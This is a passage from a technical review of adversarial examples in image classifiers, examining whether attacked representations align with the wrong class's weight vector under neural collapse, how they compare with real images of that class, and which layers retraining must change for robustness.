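The label changes once h has covered half the distance to w_t, but h must cover between 84% and 126% of that distance to finish within about 11 degrees of w_t. If attacks regularly finish in that range, the change of label alone cannot explain why.

The loss function explains alignment with the wrong class's weight vector in targeted attacks but not in untargeted ones. A targeted attack is designed to raise the probability of class t, which, for an h of a given length, is highest when h points exactly along w_t. An untargeted attack is designed only to lower the probability of y. If h is long, the best direction for that is w_t − w_y, which is 41.8 degrees from w_t. Close alignment after an untargeted attack would therefore suggest that φ, not the loss, moves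 h towards the wrong class's mean.

### Cluster leaping

Su and colleagues made the measurement most relevant to this question. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, for 400 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, using three random starts for each. By the end, the networks had long been classifying their training images perfectly and had reached neural collapse. Su and colleagues then attacked those images with ten-step PGD.

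They first grouped the attacked images by their true labels. The average representations of the ten groups no longer formed a simplex, and the images within each group no longer clustered together. Weaker attacks, with limits of 2/255 and 4/255, disrupted this arrangement less. Random noise of comparable size barely changed it, so the size of the perturbation alone cannot explain the disruption.

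Grouping by true label mixes attacked cats that the network now classifies as dogs with others that it classifies as frogs, so Su and colleagues regrouped the images by predicted label. For example, they averaged the representations of all the images that the network now classified as dogs and compared the direction of this average with the direction of the clean dog average. They measured both directions from the overall average of the clean images.

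The angles were small. Su and colleagues plot them class by class and give 0.2 radians (11.4 degrees) as a reference for scale, not as a measured average. The angle between different classes is 96.4 degrees. The averages differed in length, and some classes were predicted for many more images than others. Su and colleagues called the effect "cluster leaping" because the attack seems to move representations from one cluster to the direction of another. They reached the same conclusion on CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images.

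### Are single images aligned, or only their averages?

These angles belong to averages, and an average can point along w_t when none of the images in it do. Suppose every attack stops just past the boundary, where h is (w_y + w_t)/2 and lies 48.2 degrees from w_t. If the images predicted as t come equally from the nine other classes, their average is

½ w_t + ½ × (average of the other nine weight vectors) = ½ w_t − (1/18) w_t = (4/9) w_t

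The average points exactly along w_t because the leftover parts of the nine true classes combine into a vector along −w_t. The same cancellation would occur if every attack overshot and ended in the direction w_t − w_y. The cancellation is weaker when the true classes are unevenly represented. If half of the images come from one class and the rest come equally from the other eight, attacks that stop at the boundary produce an average 26 degrees from w_t. A small angle between averages is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it appears, at least for untargeted attacks.

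Su and colleagues also ran a targeted attack that largely avoids this problem. They perturbed images from each class to be classified as the next class on the list, and images from the last class to be classified as the first. All the attacks succeeded, so every image predicted as t had the same true class, and the leftover w_y parts could not cancel each other.

They measured the gap between the weight vectors and the new group averages m_c with

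√( Σ | w_c/|w_c| − m_c/|m_c| |² ), summed over the classes

This number would be 2.58 if each attack had stopped at the boundary, and 0.63 if each average were 0.2 radians from its weight vector. Su and colleagues report that the gap vanished during training and that the pairwise angles between the group averages approached those of a simplex. If the attacks had stopped at the boundary, groups next to each other on the list would have been 68 degrees apart and all other pairs 104 degrees apart. The attacks therefore removed, on average, almost all of the component of h along w_y.

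Individual images could still lie well off the average direction, since the scatter within each group did not shrink as it does for clean images. The result is also less surprising for a targeted attack, because the loss favours w_t. The untargeted experiment is more interesting, but averaging could distort its result. The angles for individual images after an untargeted attack would show whether each one aligns with the wrong class's weight vector, and measuring them would take little extra work with the same networks.

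### How far the attack moves h along the weight difference

In 2019, Roth and colleagues measured how individual representations moved under attack. They attacked their main network, a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, with 20 steps of PGD under the usual limit of 8/255. For each image, they recorded the change in representation, Δh, and its dot product with w_t − w_y. For comparison, they added random noise of about the same size to the clean images. For the noise, they recorded the largest dot product with any weight difference, not just with one chosen in advance, which gave the noise an advantage.

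The attack still produced much larger dot products than the noise, but it also moved h much further. This makes the dot products harder to interpret, because they depend on both length and direction. For example, if the weight difference has length 1, a Δh of length 5 with a cosine of 0.3 has a dot product of 1.5, while a better-aligned Δh of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 has a dot product of only 0.9. The experiment shows that attacks move h unusually far along the weight difference, but not how much of the total movement is in that direction.

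Roth and colleagues also found where the label changes on the straight line in pixel space from a clean image to its adversarial version. On average, the two logits were equal 43% of the way along, so most of the line lay beyond the boundary. The adversarial examples were slightly further from their nearest boundary than the clean images were, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27.

These figures allow a rough estimate of r. The lead of t over y rose at a nearly constant rate along the attack, and in a simplex that lead rises linearly with r and reaches zero at r = 0.5. If h reaches the boundary after 43% of the attack, it finishes at about r = 0.5/0.43 = 1.16, which is 8 degrees from w_t. This agrees with the small angles that Su and colleagues found. The estimate ignores any sideways movement of h, which would widen the angle, and it assumes the weight vectors form a simplex,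 which Roth and colleagues did not check.

### The turn happens late in the network

*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that the cosine between attacked and clean representations fell increasingly fast with depth. Under PGD, it was close to 0.2 in the final layers of a ResNet50 and a MobileNet, an angle of about 78 degrees. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a perturbation just large enough to change the label, typically moved the representations less. This fits the expectation that PGD overshoots the decision boundary while attacks that make smaller perturbations stay close to it. But we can infer little from this angle about where the attacked representations ended up, because a space with hundreds of dimensions contains a huge number of directions 78 degrees from the clean representation.

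In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured where perturbed images end up relative to each class. They attacked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 20 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. After each block of layers, they computed the cosine between an image's representation and the average representation of each class in the training data. They then averaged these cosines over the images of each class, which is safer than averaging the vectors because deviations in opposite directions do not cancel.

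Sun and colleagues studied a ResNet-20 whose last few layers had all collapsed to some degree. Clean images gradually became more similar to the correct class as they passed through the network. Attacked images drifted from their own class to a wrong one, and the last layers were most affected. In a ResNet-18 with no special training, the middle layers also withstood the attack better than the last ones.

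The middle layers of the ResNet-20 still carried much of the information about the correct class. In three of them, choosing the class whose average features were most similar to the image's gave the right label for more than 35% of attacked images, compared with 4.9% for the complete network. Su and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023, classifying about 40% of attacked images correctly with class averages from early layers. In those layers, attacked images clustered about as tightly as clean ones. The attacks targeted the networks' final outputs rather than these layers, so neither result shows that the method would work as a defence.

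Sun and colleagues provide the closest later check on cluster leaping, and the only one here that uses test images and compares each with the wrong class. But they did not measure angles to the weight vectors or subtract the overall average from the class averages. The outputs of these blocks normally contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated classes have positive cosines with each other. We therefore can't translate their cosines into positions on the path from w_y to w_t.

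### From training images to test images

Su and colleagues' main results come from training images, where collapse is strongest. Their clean test images did not collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* distinguishes two kinds of collapse on test data. In strong collapse, every test image lands on the mean of its correct class. In weak collapse, every test image lands on a class mean, but possibly the wrong one. Cluster leaping resembles weak collapse, except that an attacker chooses where the images land.

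The paper argues that strong collapse is practically impossible because it would have to hold even for a network trained on ten images, and anyone could then derive the best possible classifier from that network's representations. Weak collapse is possible in principle, but it did not occur in the experiments. Training on more images made collapse stronger on the test set and weaker on the training set.

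Researchers who work on neural collapse describe the evidence differently in AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), saying that they do see it on test data but that it develops much more slowly. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as collapse, since representations can draw closer together throughout training without ever shrinking to points. Kothapalli concludes that the extent of collapse on test data depends entirely on the dataset.

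These studies measure how widely images scatter around their class mean, relative to the spacing between the means. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing which data to label, notes that such a ratio cannot be used to confirm the angles between classes or the alignment of the weight vectors. So we know test images scatter more than training images, but not how much this changes the angle between an attacked test image and w_t. More scatter would probably widen the angles of individual images but might hardly affect the averages.

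Many networks also never reach the state that Su and colleagues studied. Large models often train on each example less than once on average, so they have no late phase of training in which to collapse. Even long training may not produce collapse. Koromilas and colleagues describe a case in which weight decay, a penalty on large weights, applies to the last layer but not to h. The network can shrink the weight vectors and lengthen h by the same factor, which lowers the penalty and leaves the logits unchanged, so the loss can approach zero without collapse.

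### Transformers and larger datasets

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Su and colleagues' measurement on a transformer or on the full ImageNet. Later work on attacks and simplices has studied other questions. For example, *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks* (Cao, Chen and Liu, 2025) documented how the simplex shrinks during adversarial training. We can therefore only ask whether the conditions for cluster leaping exist in larger and newer networks.

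Transformers can undergo neural collapse. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) proves that collapse is the best solution for certain transformers trained with a penalty on large weights, but not that training finds it. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) trained a small vision transformer on MNIST to 98.8% test accuracy and came close to collapse. The scatter within classes levelled off at 0.015 to 0.021, above the study's strict threshold of 0.01 but below its relaxed one of 0.05.

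That transformer also had a normalisation step just before the last layer, which kept the length of h nearly constant. An attack on such a network therefore has to change the label almost entirely by changing the direction of h. The uneven lengths that Su and colleagues found are unlikely to appear there in the same form, so a transformer would be better suited to measuring angles. However, the experiment used MNIST, a very easy dataset, and included no attacks.

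On ImageNet, the class means may not be able to form a simplex. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* that a simplex is possible only with at most d + 1 classes in d dimensions. A ResNet18 has 512 dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Collapse can still occur, but the class means form other shapes. *CÆNL* gives the range of the orthoplex regime as d + 2 to 2d classes, which is 514 to 1,024 for the ResNet18 and so includes ImageNet's 1,000.

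In that range, the closest two class directions can be at most 90 degrees apart. For two perpendicular classes, the angles change only slightly: the boundary lies 45 degrees from both weight vectors instead of 48.2, and the push towards w_t − w_y ends up 45 degrees from w_t instead of 41.8. But the angle is no longer the same for every pair of classes, so the last layer alone may make some classes easier to reach than others.

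A fair test would also have to measure the attacked images' alignment against that of ordinary members of the wrong class, because even clean ImageNet photographs lie far from their own class's weight vector.

### Why the angle cannot identify the cause

If attacked representations align with w_t, then under self-duality they align equally well with the mean of class t, so the alignment is consistent with both the weights view and the feature view. It is also consistent with the compression view if the perturbation supplies the few parts of an ordinary class-t image that φ keeps.

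We might try to break the tie by asking which of the two directions is more basic. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) prove a helpful lemma in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*. They freeze φ and train only the last layer, on one image from each of K classes. The representations z_1 to z_K have length 1 and form a simplex, and the weights start close to zero, so the network initially gives every class a probability of about 1/K. The first gradient step then moves w_k in the direction

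((K − 1)/K²) z_k − (1/K²) × (sum of the other representations) = z_k / K

The two sides are equal because the other representations add up to −z_k. Each weight vector therefore starts out aligned with its own class's representation, and by symmetry it stays aligned in later steps. Yang and colleagues add that the result also holds for many images per class if the classes are balanced. Without the symmetry of the simplex, the weight vectors do not align with the representations.

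By the lemma, once φ has arranged the classes in a simplex, ordinary training of the last layer produces weight vectors that point at them. An attacked image of a cat that φ maps to the dog direction will therefore align with w_dog, even if the last layer was added afterwards and had no part in shaping φ.

In normal training, though, the last layer learns from the representations while its weight vectors also pull each training image's h towards the vector of the correct class. Huang and colleagues used this pull when they fixed the last layer as a simplex and let φ adapt to it. The lemma shows that the weights need not be an independent cause, but not that φ was learned first.

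A network without self-duality would allow a better test. Zhao and colleagues found that the optimiser AdamW leaves a large gap between weight vectors and class means. Suppose w_t and the mean of class t were 40 degrees apart. An attacked h that finished near the class mean would favour the feature view, while one that moved along w_t − w_y with no particular tendency towards the class mean would favour the weights view. The test would need angles for individual images and an untargeted attack, since a targeted one directly rewards a high score for t. Nobody seems to have run this test.

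Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to the r/L of Khan and colleagues. Leaving out the biases, they write r, the distance from h to the boundary, as |h| cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between h and w_y − w_t. At the class means of a collapsed ten-class network, ψ is the same for every y and t, so it cannot explain why some of these networks withstand larger perturbations than others. Any difference in this limit has to come from the length of h or from how strongly φ stretches small changes.

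Yang and colleagues tested the importance of φ on MNIST, using networks with a single hidden layer. They trained some with a penalty on how strongly the hidden layer could stretch its input, some with a penalty that also covered the last layer, and some with neither. They then replaced each network's last layer with a new one, fitted to the frozen representations by logistic regression. The networks whose penalty had covered only the hidden layer needed the largest perturbations before their predicted labels changed. All the new last layers were fitted the same way, so the advantage must have come from φ.

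## Whether a perturbed input looks like a normal member of the wrong class inside the network

The representation h of a perturbed cat image can point exactly along w_dog without resembling the representation of any dog photograph. The angle between h and w_dog doesn't measure the length of h or its distance from the representations of ordinary dogs. The table lists some possible positions of h in a collapsed ten-class network, with weight vectors and class means of length 1 and h measured from the overall average. In every row, the network predicts class t, and t also has the nearest class mean.

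| Position of h | Angle to w_t | Distance from the class mean of t |
|---|---|---|
| At the class mean | 0° | 0 |
| Same direction, half as long | 0° | 0.50 |
| Same direction, twice as long | 0° | 1.00 |
| Class mean plus a step of length 1 that affects no logit | 45° | 1.00 |
| Just past the boundary with class y | 48.2° | 0.75 |

Ordinary training images of class t lie very close to their class mean in such a network. The representation that is twice as long is perfectly aligned with w_t, but it is further from those images than the representation that has barely crossed the boundary.

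### Distances to real photographs

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, compared attacked images with real photographs of both classes. They started from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and attacked each one ten times, aiming at the ten classes that the networks considered least likely. Each attack tried to fool three networks at once. For every attacked image, they took the activity of the last convolutional layer, which comes shortly before h, and computed two ratios:

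r₁ = (average distance to real images of the true class) / (average distance between real images of that class)

r₂ = (average distance to real images of the target class) / (average distance between real images of the two classes)

An ordinary photograph of the true class scores about 1 on both.

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| r₂ | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

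The attacked images had moved away from their own class and towards the target. To judge whether they looked like normal members of the target class, we would also need the r₂ of a real photograph of that class, which depends on how tightly the classes cluster. Suppose two photographs of one class are typically 1 apart and the class means are also 1 apart. If the scatter is spread over many unrelated directions, photographs of different classes are then about 1.41 apart. An image exactly at the target's class mean would have an r₂ of 0.50, a real member of the target class 0.71, and an image halfway between the classes 0.79. With these invented distances, the measured values would put the attacked images between about half and three quarters of the way to the target class.

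Dong and colleagues also found a neuron in VGG-16 that responded to the heads of birds in ordinary photographs. It responded to attacked images of other objects if the network classified them as birds, but not to attacked images of birds. In all three networks, the activations of neurons that responded to more specific concepts matched the predicted class more closely and the visible content less.

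Small-scale tests with linear probes support the same conclusion. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one concept from a layer's activity. In exploratory work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, an attack gradually changed an image's label from lemon to tomato. In the last layer, the reading for the lemon's oval shape fell and the reading for a sphere rose, while the sphere reading in the early and middle layers stayed the same. When the target was a banana, which is also yellow, the reading for yellow did not change. The attack seems to have changed the readings that distinguish the two classes, but not one they share. However, these are only a few examples, and the probes may have detected something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself.

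### Neighbours from the wrong class

If attacked images resemble the wrong class inside the network, their nearest neighbours there should belong to that class. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this on a ResNet-18 with standard training, attacking test images with 20 steps of PGD and a limit of 8/255. For each image, they found the training images with the closest representations in the penultimate layer. They recorded how often the majority class among these neighbours matched the network's prediction, correct or not.

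| | Nearest neighbour | 100 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 74.8% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, attacked | 96.3% | 98.0% |

By this measure, attacked images fit their predicted class better than clean images do, probably because clean test images include borderline cases, while PGD keeps perturbing an image after its label has changed.

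However, every row of the first table would pass this test, because a representation has a nearest training image no matter how far away that image is. In a fully collapsed network, the predicted class is always the one with the nearest class mean, so agreement would be close to 100% for any input, including random noise. The ResNet-18 had evidently not collapsed this far on CIFAR-100, since the prediction did not match the nearest neighbour for a quarter of the clean images. Agreement was also lower in an adversarially trained network, at only 68.0% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. So the result is informative about which class is nearest, but not about how near it is.

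Park and colleagues also found that the smallest distance between an attacked CIFAR-10 image and a training image of a different class ranged from 0.9 to 1.8 across classes, compared with 1.4 to 9.0 for clean test images. The most distant images within a single class were over 20 apart. At least some attacked images therefore land very close to real members of another class, although the smallest distances come from the closest pairs, which are not typical.

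*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, by Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), goes further and reports that attacked MNIST digits formed clusters overlapping the clean clusters of the target class. They had trained the network to send each digit to a fixed point for its class, and they plotted the results with t-SNE, a method that arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. The overlap is partly a result of the attack's objective, which was to bring each representation as close as possible to the target's fixed point. The network also had only ten outputs, one per class, which left no spare dimensions where an abnormality could show. But Joe and colleagues also found similar overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in three networks with existing detection methods.

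They then trained a network to map attacked images to a point of their own. This lowered the worst-case success rate of attacks by up to 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, compared with existing detectors. The pixels of an attacked image must therefore contain enough information to tell it from a real member of the target class, at least for the attacks tested. An ordinary φ discards much of that information or doesn't make it easy to see.

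### Representations that natural images rarely produce

Dong and colleagues' study also contains evidence that attacked images don't resemble normal members of the wrong class. For each class, they fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the representations of the training images. They then scored each image by how probable its representation was under the curve of its predicted class. A randomly chosen attacked image scores lower than a randomly chosen real one 82% of the time for AlexNet, 85% for VGG-16 and 93% for ResNet-18. The attacked images were closer to the target class than their originals were, but most were unusual members of it.

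In one example, an attack made a network classify a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, as a moving van. One of the neurons that most influenced the decision detects birds, and real pictures of vans would seldom activate it. The attack had added evidence for the van without removing all the evidence for the bird.

A bell-curve test might also flag the representations in what Su and colleagues call cluster leaping, because they vary in length and are widely scattered, even if their angles to w_t are small.

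In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) make the strongest claim, that attacks on standard networks produce activity that natural images do not, while attacks on robust networks imitate natural activity. They recorded the activity of a ResNet-50 after each of its four main blocks, for natural and attacked images, and plotted it with t-SNE and two similar methods. After the last block, the two barely overlapped, even though many of the samples must have come from the background of the pictures. Some difference was visible after the first block, and this and a separate retraining experiment led them to place the weakness in the early layers. In an adversarially trained network, the natural and attacked distributions matched closely.

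A convolutional layer produces one vector for each position in the image, and Siddiqui and Breuel plotted these vectors individually. Their plots do not show h, the average over all positions, which is all the last layer receives. Suppose there are 49 positions, and a natural image of a car gives a "wheel" entry of 7 at seven of them and 0 elsewhere, while an attacked image gives 1 at every position. The two images would look completely different in a plot of positions, but the last layer would receive a "wheel" entry of 1 for both.

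### What flat maps can and cannot show

Joe and colleagues used the same plotting method as Siddiqui and Breuel but came to the opposite conclusion. Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, measured how much such maps depend on the method and the attack. They ran three untargeted attacks on the 9,276 CIFAR-10 test images that their network, similar to a ResNet-18, classified correctly. The attacks were the one-step fast gradient sign method and a ten-step close relative of PGD, both with a limit of 3/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They reduced the 512 entries of h to two and checked whether the clean image nearest to each attacked image on the map belonged to the class the network predicted for the attacked image.

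| How the map was made | One step | Ten steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, clean and attacked images together | 86.2% | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| t-SNE, clean and attacked images together | 85.5% | 99.5% | 21.4% |
| Two directions of greatest variance | 29.0% | 40.6% | 19.7% |
| UMAP, fitted to clean images only | 15.9% | 13.8% | 12.0% |

UMAP is a method similar to t-SNE. For the same ten-step examples in the same network, agreement ranges from 99.5% down to 13.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The low figures in the third row are unsurprising because ten evenly spread classes need nine dimensions, so a two-dimensional map must place some of them on top of each other. The last row seems to reflect a problem with how UMAP adds new points to an existing map. A version that places points with a neural network reached 97.7% for the ten-step attack, even though its map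 was also based on clean images only.

Agreement also depends on the strength of the attack. On the maps that work best, it is nearly perfect for ten-step attacks, lower for one-step attacks and poor for Carlini-Wagner. Steinberg and Munro leave the cause of the poor Carlini-Wagner result open, but a likely one is that an attack that minimizes the perturbation stops near the decision boundary, where the nearest clean image could belong to either class. Their plots fit this explanation, because the Carlini-Wagner aeroplanes gather just outside the aeroplane cluster. Some also lie in a region with almost no clean images.

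On the map made with the neural-network version of UMAP, aeroplanes classified as ships after the one-step attack lay on the left of the ship cluster, and those from the ten-step attack lay on the right. A fixed map always sends the same h to the same place, so the two attacks must have produced different representations. The map does not show how different they were, because it can stretch small distances and shrink large ones. Overlap is even harder to interpret, since representations that differ in hundreds of dimensions can share a spot on a two-dimensional map.

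The separate clusters in Siddiqui and Breuel's plots can be consistent with the near-perfect agreement that Park and colleagues found, even apart from the difference between positions and averages. When t-SNE arranges natural and attacked samples together, it separates them if the nearest neighbours of attacked samples are mostly other attacked samples. A small shift shared by all attacked samples could cause this. Park and colleagues looked for neighbours only among clean training images, so such a shift would hardly affect their result.

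### How attacked images respond to noise

Roth and colleagues looked for an abnormality in how h moves instead of where it is. Their test takes an image that the network labels t, adds random noise η many times, and records how much each other class c gains on t:

average over η of (w_c − w_t) · (φ(x + η) − φ(x))

For natural images, these gains are usually small. For attacked images, noise partly undoes the attack, and the true class's gain is noticeably larger than the others. Roth and colleagues standardised the gains for each pair of classes and flagged an image if any gain exceeded a threshold. The test detected 93.8% to 99.1% of PGD examples on three CIFAR-10 networks and at least 99.6% on five ImageNet networks. It wrongly flagged 0.2% to 1.9% of clean images.

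When noise is added to attacked images, the probability of the true class on average rises faster than that of any other class but never becomes the highest, so noise alone does not normally restore the correct label. A second classifier could still work out the true class from these gains, which raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7% for the largest CIFAR-10 network.

This is probably because an attacked image has hardly moved in pixel space. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, its distance from the original averaged 7.5% of its distance from the nearest other image in the dataset. Roth and colleagues found that the wrong label occupies a narrow cone around the attack direction, surrounded by the true class. Random noise tends to push the image out of the cone.

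Roth and colleagues still detected 71% to 81% of attacked images when the attacker knew about their test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later defeated it and twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), so not all adversarial examples share this signature.

Even when the signature is present, it is weak evidence of where h lies. An attacked cat image and a real dog image could have the same h and still respond differently to noise, because the response depends on the values of φ near each image.

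Most of the disagreement therefore disappears once we separate the direction of h from its position. The measured angles and the neighbours' classes show that strong attacks turn h towards the wrong class. The bell-curve scores, the unequal lengths and the wide scatter show that h often lies in an unusual part of that class's region. A more direct test would compare attacked images with clean test images that have the same predicted label, on three quantities that two-dimensional maps mix together: the length of the representation, its distance from the class mean and its components in directions that affect no logit.

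### Confident answers for images of noise

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli address the reverse question of whether all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class resemble that class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that it assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start from random pixels and follow the gradient that raises the probability of cat, stopping when it passes 90%.

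Their main measure of the set's size is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, it equals

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

One estimate of dimension divides the square of the summed variances by the sum of their squares. A variance of 1 in three directions and none elsewhere gives 9/3 = 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 3.5% further away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only 0.14% further in 500. This second estimate is too low when the samples are sparse.

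The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for natural images of a class. The second estimate was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. The network was over 90% confident that the samples were cats or trucks, although they looked like random noise to people, so a confident classification does not require an image that resembles the class.

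The paper argues that this explains adversarial examples, because if the set of "cat" images extends in nearly every direction, every dog photograph must be close to it. In a simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The squared difference between two random points averages 1/6 in each dimension. A d-dimensional set that is wide enough can cancel the difference in d of them, leaving a squared distance of (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. But a perturbation of 8/255 in every pixel value has a squared length of only 3.0. The model shows why more dimensions would bring the set closer, but not why it is close enough for the usual attack to reach.

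The researchers then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay further from those sets. The average squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. The table gives some of the participation ratios for single classes.

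| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio | Samples that people can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | None |
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Horse, dog |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Deer, dog, horse |

Even the most robust networks averaged about 250 over all ten classes. The network in the second row complicates the claim that robustness requires low dimension, because it resisted attacks on 43% of images even though some of its sets filled nearly the whole space.

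The sampling method also accounts for part of the correlation. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost identical to the noise they started from, and pure noise has a participation ratio near 3,072. A high ratio may therefore be another sign that the set is close to random images, rather than the reason it is close. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, not the dimension of the set. Strictly, the set has 3,072 dimensions in all 18 networks, because the probability changes smoothly with the pixels, so any image above 90% is surrounded by others above 90%.

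Using the same 90% threshold for every network may also have exaggerated the differences between them. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, so an example must be unusually clear to reach 90%, whereas many ordinary photographs reach it in a standard network.

The researchers repeated the measurement on CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing its representation with that of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". The phrase's representation takes the place of a weight vector. Natural photographs typically reach a cosine of about 0.3 (73 degrees) with a simple description, and white noise reaches about 0.25. Starting from noise, the researchers raised the cosine to 0.6 (53 degrees). The resulting images still looked like noise, but their representations were much better aligned with the phrase than those of real photographs. These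 images had a participation ratio of over 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. A phrase of random letters, which no photograph could match, gave nearly the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom".

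## What changes inside a network when it is made robust

Angles and distances describe where an attack leaves h, but not which layers are responsible. Retraining some layers against attacks while the others keep their old weights can help identify them. Retraining the end of the network should help if the last layer's weights cause the vulnerability, but the retraining has to start earlier if the cause is the features φ extracts from the image.

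### Retraining one part at a time

Siddiqui and Breuel ran this experiment in 2021 on two VGG and two ResNet networks. They split each network into six modules, from the first convolution to the classification layer. After training the whole network, they reset some modules to random weights and retrained only those, switching from standard training to training on attacked images or the reverse. In one version, they reset the first two modules of a standard network and retrained them on attacked images, with the four later modules frozen. They then attacked the whole hybrid network with 200 steps of PGD, so the attack could exploit a weakness in either the retrained or the frozen modules.

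| Original training | Modules retrained | Retraining | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Early | Adversarial | Becomes robust |
| Standard | Late only | Adversarial | Stays vulnerable |
| Adversarial | First two | Standard | Loses its robustness, with little change in clean accuracy |
| Adversarial | Late only | Standard | Stays robust |

In all four cases, robustness depended on how the early modules had been trained. A standard network became robust with its last layer frozen, so a robust network can use the last-layer weight vectors of a vulnerable one. Late modules trained only on clean images were robust when their input came from adversarially trained early modules. Yang and colleagues found similar results on MNIST when they fitted new last layers to frozen representations.

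Retraining the late modules failed even though they hold most of a ResNet's parameters, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure. Siddiqui and Breuel also moved the cut-off through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest gain, but robustness kept rising for about seven layers before levelling off. They then tried every combination of modules, and none was robust without adversarially trained early modules. Even resetting a single early layer to untrained weights, with no retraining, tended to raise accuracy under attack. This fits the idea that standard training makes φ more sensitive in some directions than random weights would.

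With larger images, the important modules are later in the network. On ImageNette, the later modules mattered somewhat more. On the full ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered a lot, although robustness was still poor when the first two modules kept their standard weights. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that a network has to combine information from a wider area when the object fills more pixels. The exact position of the shift is uncertain because the ImageNet result comes from a single ResNet-50, trained with a one-step attack that takes less computation and a limit of 4/255. They did not test transformers.

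Late layers can't repair the damage an attack does in frozen early layers. If the early layers produce the same activity for an attacked cat and an attacked dog, the later layers must give both images the same label, so at least one label is wrong. If the two activities are only nearly the same, a later layer can still separate them, but its boundary will be so close to both that a slightly different attack would cross it.

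This also helps reconcile the experiment with the finding of Sun and colleagues that attacked images drift to the wrong class mainly in the last layers. Suppose each of four blocks triples the displacement caused by the attack. A displacement of 0.01 grows to 0.03, 0.09, 0.27 and finally 0.81, so it stays small until the last blocks. Reducing the factor to 1 in any one block would cut the final displacement to 0.27, but the late blocks may not be able to make this change. If the attack moves the activity along the same directions that distinguish cats from dogs, a late block that suppresses those directions also loses the ability to tell the classes apart.

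### The same weights can mean something else

A defender of the weights view can reply that the frozen last layer is no longer the same in any important sense, because each entry of h may now measure something different.

In the earlier example of outline and texture, a typical cat has an outline of 1 and a texture of 0.1, and an attacker can shift each by 0.2. Suppose the last layer adds the two entries of h, and a positive sum means cat.

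| | Entries of h | Clean cat | Attacked cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard φ | Outline, 40 × texture | 5.0 | −3.2 |
| Retrained φ | Outline, outline again | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The last layer's weights are (1, 1) in both networks. But when the score is written in terms of the input, its weights change from (1, 40) to (2, 0), and these weights determine how much an attacker can shift the score.

The reply is correct, but it drops the claim that the last layer is to blame. It now concerns the weight difference translated into pixels, Jᵀ(w_t − w_y), which depends on every layer. The feature view is compatible with this and adds only that the vector corresponds to patterns that really do predict the label.

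The retraining experiment does not test that addition. Early layers respond to edges and fine textures, which could plausibly include brittle but useful patterns. But if the early layers were sensitive to patterns that don't help predict the class, as in Nakkiran's examples, retraining them would help just as much. A test would have to combine the two experiments by attacking a hybrid with robust early layers, relabeling the resulting images as Ilyas and colleagues did, and checking whether a new network can still learn from them.

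### What the early layers still know about an attacked image

The early layers of a standard network still keep a good deal of information about the true class. Su and colleagues built nearest-centre classifiers from class averages in those layers, and these classified about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly in both the training and test sets.

The attacks targeted the network's output rather than its first layers, so the 40% measures only how well an attack on one classifier transfers to another that shares those layers. It doesn't necessarily contradict Siddiqui and Breuel, who found the early layers to be the weak point.

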